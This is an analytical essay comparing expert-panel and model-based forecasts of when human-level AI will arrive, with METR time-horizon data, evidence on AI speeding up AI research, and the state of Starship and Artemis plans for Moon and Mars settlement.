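Shorter-term forecasts by similar groups can be checked without waiting until 2050. The best-documented case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants also tried to persuade each other, and could earn money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

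By 2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. For the four questions about AI's performance on tests, the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
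| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances would get all four wrong together. The table is therefore better read as one large surprise about AI than as four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Because the results are linked, the joint probability could have been as high as the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

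By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide directly from the air than the 0.01 million tonnes captured in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

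The same tournament's forecasts were too low for software and too high for industrial equipment. The evidence on equipment is thin, since it covers only two climate technologies, but a Mars base is more like a carbon capture plant than a mathematics test because someone has to fund, build and maintain it. If the pattern holds, human-level AI will arrive earlier than forecasters expect and the physical milestones later. The gap between them would then be longer than the forecasts suggest, unless AI speeds up construction.

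Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the tournament gives little reason to trust one group over the other. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

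Short-term accuracy also did not show whose long-term views to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' scores on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

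The experts were also an unusual group. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. The experts who stayed may have taken dramatic forecasts more or less seriously than other experts would.

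### Newer forecasts have also been too low

The institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. In its fourth round, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers. That makes the result less dramatic, but AI still reached the level expected for 2030 about five years early.

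Something similar happened during the eighth round, when the institute asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

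The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics in about 2054. The survey's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than expected, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The panel came closer in 2025, when its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd, a member of the panel, had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major problem by the end of 2027.

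Forecasts about AI's use in the economy were closer to the outcomes. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

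Some groups have also forecast test scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the online survey whose respondents gave 2030 for human-level AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were a little too low for a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%) and 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test. Their success over one year lends some support to their earlier date for human-level AI, but people can forecast next year's test scores well without being right about how AI will handle every kind of intellectual work.

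The panel's date of 2050 therefore looks too late, though nobody can say by how much. Its members answered in spring 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics, and they had already been raising their estimates of AI's importance. But the largest errors involved tasks whose answers are easy to check. Much professional work is not like that, and the panel's test requires AI to be good at nearly all professional work. The same 28-year correction can't be applied to the panel's date, because it would wrongly put human-level AI in 2022.

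### The dispute over the panel's scenario question

The institute's first report on the panel described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Many readers took this figure as the experts' chance of rapid progress.

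The institute had not asked for that probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, first noticed the problem, and the fullest account comes from the forum's pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. A footnote in the report described yet another question, about the probability that the panel would choose a scenario. These three questions have different answers:

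- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

An example from titotal shows why the chance of rapid progress can differ from the chance that a panel chooses "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

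The best answer to the third question depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose the expert instead expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The average share is again 36%, although neither outcome would produce that share. The institute penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average, 36%. If it penalised just the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

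By the same arithmetic, an expert with these views of the panel who answered 23% would put the chance of rapid progress at only about 4%, because 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 is roughly 0.23. An expert who expected every panelist to judge correctly would give the same answer if they thought the chance was 23%, so the published figure is compatible with either belief.

Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not restate at the end what respondents were supposed to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later wrote that he had misread it. If others did the same, some answers are probabilities and others are predicted shares, and nobody can now tell which are which.

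The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the question's design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can score the forecasts by counting votes. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but replied that only a few of its 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that this question was the one most readers cared about. titotal suggested asking directly for the chance of rapid progress, then adding a question about the panel's vote that the institute could score.

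Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, predicted a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it as the closest match, but calling that much progress "slow" may have raised their sense of how much was normal.

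The slow scenario assumed that AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, but by the autumn of 2026 AI's results in mathematics had already gone beyond that. A panelist in 2030 could therefore find that AI has far exceeded the slow scenario in intellectual work while household robots have barely reached it, and would have to choose one label for both. A forecast of off-Earth settlement needs separate answers for intellectual and physical work, because a settlement depends heavily on machines that can do physical work.

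### Asking about AI and settlement together

None of the AI questions above mentions space. Combining one of their dates with a separate forecast for settlement would only put limits on the probability of both happening, as explained earlier.

Group averages also hide whether the people who give one event a high chance tend to do the same for others. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Forecasts of new technology may follow a similar pattern. Suppose half of a panel gives human-level AI a 90% chance by some date and a Mars base a 10% chance, while the other half gives 10% and 1%. Even if every member treats the two events as independent, their estimates of the chance of both average 4.55%. Multiplying the panel's averages for each event, 50% and 5.5%, gives only 2.75%.

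Asking each person for conditional probabilities would avoid this problem. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters gave such estimates. For one question, they assumed that AI would match top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, then estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast.

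A question about settlement could take the same form. Forecasters would estimate the chance that a community is raising families on the Moon or Mars within ten years of AI passing the panel's test, and the chance of such a community by the same date if AI has not passed. The difference between the two estimates would show how much each forecaster expects AI to help, although part of it could reflect other causes, such as wealth and peace, which would help both AI and spaceflight.

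The wording would need care because many people would give settlement a very low chance, and estimates of low chances are unstable. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, their estimates were about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The odds version also listed examples of unlikely events, which may have caused part of the drop. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. One reader replied that even a thousandfold effect would change the conclusions. An error of that size would matter as much for settlement, where it could turn a chance of 1 in 100 into 1 in 100,000.

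## Measured AI progress and the timeline models built on it

Forecasters can measure how fast AI is improving and calculate when it will reach a given level, instead of asking people for dates. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast uses this method and puts the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts more than twenty years earlier than the expert panel's median. Whether to believe it depends on what the measurements capture and how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

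### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. AI is usually several times faster than humans on the tasks it completes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates the figure. The organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

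A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

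Horizons have grown very quickly, from 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

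METR's individual time horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a 2026 reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

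The doubling time matters more for a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the present rate it would shift a predicted date by a little over four months, but an error in the growth rate adds up with every doubling.

A tenfold increase in AI time horizons is also easier to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 probably came from passing through this easier range. The best models' horizons are now far beyond it and still doubling quickly, so it can't explain the recent pace.

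The larger doubt is about what the tasks leave out. Nearly all of them involve software, and all are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people METR timed were new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, and somebody who knew the project might need much less time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI's performance also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

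The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a wide gap between AI's performance on tests and in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the present rate. The delay would stay at a modest 18 months if both horizons grew equally fast, but Naam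 found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR-based extrapolations. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but if the difference persists, the delay will keep growing.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures whether AI agents can complete freelance projects that clients have paid for. Evaluators compare each AI result with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's result is at least as good.

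In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or one project in forty. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, so the typical leading model is well behind the best one. Still, the sixteenfold rise in the top score over thirteen months is strong evidence that AI is improving on more than artificial tests.

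Freelance projects are still easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because they come with a written brief and end with a finished product, whereas an employee has to work out what needs doing and remember what colleagues decided last month. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of staff. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a later test of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, in which none met the employee standard.

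An AI that scores 65% could not necessarily replace 65% of the staff, because a report that meets two thirds of its requirements still needs somebody to notice what is missing and fix it. This may be why people who use the same model can disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, but added that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

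### How far AI is speeding up AI research

AI research matters most for the forecasts, because progress there could make all later progress faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. The company had its own models rate how far Claude had automated each piece of work.

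When Claude leads a quarter of the work, research speeds up less than that share might suggest. Suppose that work used to take 26% of staff time, and Claude cut the time to zero while everything else took as long as before. The company would finish the same research about 1.35 times as fast, because 74% of the work would remain. If Claude eliminated 90% of the work, research would be only ten times as fast. The tasks that still needed people would limit the pace, although Claude can also speed up work it does not lead and run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

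METR used unusual access to Anthropic's internal data to try to measure the overall effect, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important piece of evidence for early dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main finding, which is that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

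Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz, who found the result unsurprising, acknowledged that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single large jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no change in the underlying pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models Anthropic has not released.

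A small experiment points in the same direction. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The experiment compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But it covered only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

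### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses evidence like this to forecast when AI milestones will arrive. Its model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upward for software improvements that get more out of the same chips.

1. The model starts from present trends in computing power, the number of researchers and the quality of software.
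2. It estimates how much effective compute AI would need to replace the leading company's software engineers, which is the Automated Coder milestone.
3. As AI takes over more coding, researchers can test more ideas, so software improves faster and effective compute grows faster.
4. AI also gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, which speeds up progress again.
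5. The model repeats the loop until AI reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher, and then of Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

The original version used METR's time horizon for the second step. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 the forecasters added two methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level they would expect from a company with an Automated Coder. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the company's software engineers.

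The simplest form of the uplift method needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated present uplift at 2, meaning AI makes engineers twice as fast. He assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these assumptions, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

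| Assumption changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 45 | Spring 2030 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | Autumn 2028 |

The date depends much more on present uplift and its rate of growth than on the final threshold, and neither of those two inputs is well measured. The uplift of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026, and the 1.04 from the low end of a METR study. METR thinks its own figure is too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of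 its small sample and the framing of its questions. Kokotajlo's numbers are a compromise between sources that nobody has reconciled.

After the Automated Coder, the most important assumption is how much extra researchers help when computing power does not grow with them. A company might run a million AI researchers but have only enough chips for a few large experiments at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats this as one of the biggest unknowns: progress "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". The August version of the model includes one such delay, the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, and this made very fast progress less likely. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing, which could make progress faster.

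The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. Brendan Halstead lowered his probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, to allow for problems the model might have missed. Eli Lifland moved his dates later for similar reasons, including a possible shortage of training data.

### How the dates moved in 2026

Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to METR's new tasks, results from newer models, a shorter estimate of the doubling time, and a lower estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs at 80% reliability. Kokotajlo cut that requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, the cut brings the date forward by about six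 months, so roughly a third of the total shift came from his judgment rather than from the trend.

The forecast dates moved slightly earlier again in August. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and in November Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher up to 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and used several methods to estimate what would follow.

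| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much faster Anthropic's research tasks are moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each gain in AI's test scores speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
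| Run the full model, keeping only results that match the 1.7 times speedup | February 2027 |

The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the final forecast. If the acceleration at Anthropic is a temporary jump, most of these dates are too early.

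The model had also failed to predict the acceleration. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November. The forecasters suggested several explanations but reached no firm conclusion. The surprise suggests that progress is faster than they thought, but such a large error over three months also suggests that the model's forecasts for the next twelve months are not very reliable.

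The forecasters' 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, during 2027. In an earlier comparison, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. Yet by November, AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. Because other measures had been behind, this one may be an early sign of what is coming or an overestimate.

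### The case for later dates

Critics of these timeline models argue that AI companies train their systems on the kinds of task that tests contain. Computers can check answers in coding and mathematics, so an AI can practise these tasks millions of times, and test designers favour them for the same reason. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

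In 2025 a sceptic could extend this argument to nearly all practical work, since AI agents failed at almost every freelance project. Results on the Remote Labor Index have since made that version untenable, and AI's results in mathematics have weakened the claim that it can only repeat what is in its training data. The objection still holds for judgment. In June, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task, and concluded that it probably could not reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Stronger models had similar weaknesses in November. A Superhuman AI Researcher would need this kind of judgment to choose a research direction.

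Reliability is another reason to expect delays. A 50% success rate is useful when somebody can check the result and try again, but many professionals need to be right nearly every time. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task in each hour's worth of human work. If it succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of only 35 minutes. Reaching 99% reliability on 40-hour tasks would then take about six more doublings of the time horizon, or 22 months at the present rate. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but has not measured them at 99% because that would take many more tasks. On these assumptions, reliability delays human-level AI by only a couple of years.

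People often cite driverless cars as a reason to doubt such calculations. Many executives and engineers predicted they would be common long before now, and Cruise, once a leading developer, has closed. A car that handles ordinary traffic well can still fail in rare situations, and engineers need years of driving to discover them. Companies also need permission to use public roads. *My AI Opinions* estimates that regulation delayed Waymo, which does carry passengers without a driver, by about five years.

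Like driverless cars, an AI doctor or air traffic controller would face the problem of rare, dangerous errors and would need permission to operate. An AI company can let its models write code and run experiments without a licence, and can usually discard a failed experiment with little harm. The history of driverless cars is therefore a good reason to expect slow adoption of AI in many professions, but a weaker reason to expect humans to keep doing AI research.

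Regulation could slow AI research too, but the AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that it won't. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause because they expect dangerous systems in 2027. Such a pause would make their dates too early even if the model were right. A forecast of whether milestones will fall in the same decade depends on the actual dates, so it has to include the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

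The objection about physical work has weakened least in 2026, because neither METR's time horizon nor the Remote Labor Index tests AI's ability to handle objects. Robots matter little for when AI can do office work, but much more for building on the Moon.

A shortage of computing power could also slow progress. *My AI Opinions* expects one around 2028, soon after the AI Futures Project's main dates, and warns that better software may depend on more computing power than people assume. Its forecast falls between the model's and the panel's. It gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. It also gives a 50% chance that AI will then take ten years or more to do half of those jobs in practice.

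### Why the models give earlier dates than the panels

Part of the difference comes from what each group forecasts. The AI Futures Project's dates are for the first such system, which might exist only inside a laboratory. The panel's test also requires commercial release, a limited cost and agreement from most panelists. Those requirements could add several years, but they are unlikely to add twenty.

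Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the feedback loop between better AI and faster research. A panelist who extrapolates from past progress, or starts from how slowly most technologies have changed the economy, may give that loop little weight. The panel also answered about six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. But the model's dates depend heavily on that one company's research and on the kind of work AI does best.

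Waiting for human-level AI would test forecasts much more strongly if it arrives than if it doesn't, so intermediate signs will be more informative. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%. Its arrival by then would favour the first forecaster by ten to one, but its absence would favour the second by only about two to one, because the first had also given that outcome a 50% chance.

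A longer time horizon alone would do little to settle whether the early dates are right. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about a hundred times longer by late 2028, equivalent to roughly two years of human work, but critics could still say that the tasks are too tidy. They would find it much harder to explain AI that designed tests METR's staff wanted to use, or that met Epoch's standard for its own employees across most of their work. The early dates would also be more plausible if internal horizons at OpenAI and Google grew as fast as METR's.

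METR could test the feedback loop most directly by repeating its assessment of Anthropic. Under the model, the 1.7 times speedup should rise steeply during 2027 as Claude takes over more research. If Claude comes to lead most of the work but progress is still only about twice as fast as before, then computing power or human judgment is limiting the loop, and dates nearer the panel's become more likely.

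## Engineering evidence on when people could settle the Moon or Mars

Before anyone can settle the Moon or Mars, rockets have to deliver heavy cargo there cheaply, and doctors have to find out whether children can grow up healthy in low gravity. Rocket engineers made rapid progress in 2026. Research on low gravity has hardly begun, and it may affect the date of a settlement more than rocketry does.

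### What Starship has shown so far

SpaceX's plans for the Moon and Mars depend on Starship, a two-stage rocket about 120 metres tall. The booster, Super Heavy, lifts the rocket off the ground and returns to Earth within minutes. The upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, carries cargo or people onward. SpaceX plans to reuse both stages because a settlement could need thousands of flights.

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight, although one of the ship's six engines shut down during the climb. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that SpaceX's commentator told viewers the ship would not enter orbit, then announced about ten minutes later that it would. The ship released 26 satellites and came down after less than two orbits instead of the planned six.

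The next flight, on 13 and 14 November, went much better. According to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026), the ship flew for about 22 and a half hours, relit an engine to leave orbit and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms. The catch came about eleven weeks later than Musk had hoped in August, when he aimed to attempt it by the end of that month. SpaceX called off a catch of the booster, which splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico. Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, notes that the company has recovered three boosters of an early version and reused two, but has yet to recover one of the current version. It has not reflown a ship. Musk aims to reuse both stages rapidly in 2027.

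The largest gap is refuelling in orbit. Starship reaches Earth orbit with little propellant left, so tankers have to refill it before it can leave for the Moon or Mars. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants in orbit since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen from one ship to another. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reports that by August SpaceX had only moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside a single ship. The two flights since then each launched one ship, so the company still has not tried a transfer between two ships.

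A Moon landing would take more than 11 Starship launches, according to an audit described in RTTNews' *NASA raises concerns over SpaceX's lunar landing timeline* (2026). If it took 12 launches and each had a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 12 would succeed is 54%. SpaceX could replace a lost tanker, but during the delay propellant in the waiting ship would slowly boil away, and a ship bound for Mars could miss its departure window.

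Starship also has yet to land on another world, take off from one, or keep a crew alive. Mars poses a difficulty that the Moon does not, because its atmosphere is thick enough to heat an arriving ship but too thin to slow it down fully. The heaviest rover on Mars weighs about a tonne, while a Starship with its cargo would weigh well over a hundred tonnes.

### Returning to the Moon

NASA has hired two companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, to build lunar landers. Creech's *NASA'S Human Landing System*, a presentation by the manager of the lander programme, gives the current schedule. In 2027 the Artemis III crew will practise docking with both landers in Earth orbit. Artemis IV should land astronauts in early 2028, and Artemis V should land them again late that year. Until early 2026, Artemis III was supposed to make the landing, according to *Artemis Rewritten* (Chandra, 2026).

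NASA will choose a lander only after testing shows which one is ready, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). It also wants each lander to touch down without a crew first, which makes a crewed landing in early 2028 very hard for Starship. In February SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, but by December Musk hoped for one in 2028 and saw a good chance of a crewed landing by the end of that year, according to IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026). The target for the uncrewed landing therefore slipped by at least nine months between February and December.

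The early 2028 date depends on Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander, which is also late. As of October, the company still had to land a smaller cargo version and return its New Glenn rocket to flight. NASA's inspector general found delays and technical problems at both companies, although fixed prices had limited contract growth to 6% at SpaceX and less than 1% at Blue Origin.

In 2019, NASA set its first target date for the landing as 2024. IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027* lists the later targets of 2025, 2026 and mid-2027. The date has slipped by a little over three years in nearly eight, or about five months per year. If it keeps slipping at that rate, astronauts will land around the start of 2029.

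Some experts expect a much longer delay. A review panel quoted in jatan.space's *Everything you should know and track about NASA's Apollo-style Artemis rejig* thought that Starship would probably not be ready to land people within the next few years. One reason was that the necessary version had not flown, but it has since reached orbit twice. The panel also doubted that Starship's lander, which is narrow and 52 metres tall, could land safely on rough ground near the lunar south pole, and no test has yet shown that it can. The problem is much smaller for Blue Moon, which is 16 metres tall.

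Building a Moon base takes far more than landing there. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports that in March NASA paused Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, to put its resources into a surface base. Astronomy's *NASA's $30B plan to build a Moon base* gives 2032 as the target for continuous presence there. The 2036 date for the permanent outpost fits the equipment schedule better, because NASA does not expect Blue Origin to deliver a habitat before fiscal year 2033, which begins in October 2032.

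Even 2036 leaves little room for setbacks. The plan involves 79 launches and 73 landers in 11 years, or nearly seven landers a year. Only half of the uncrewed lunar landings attempted this century have succeeded, according to Scientific American. Companies should improve with practice, but if half of NASA's landers crashed, the agency would need about twice as many to deliver the same equipment.

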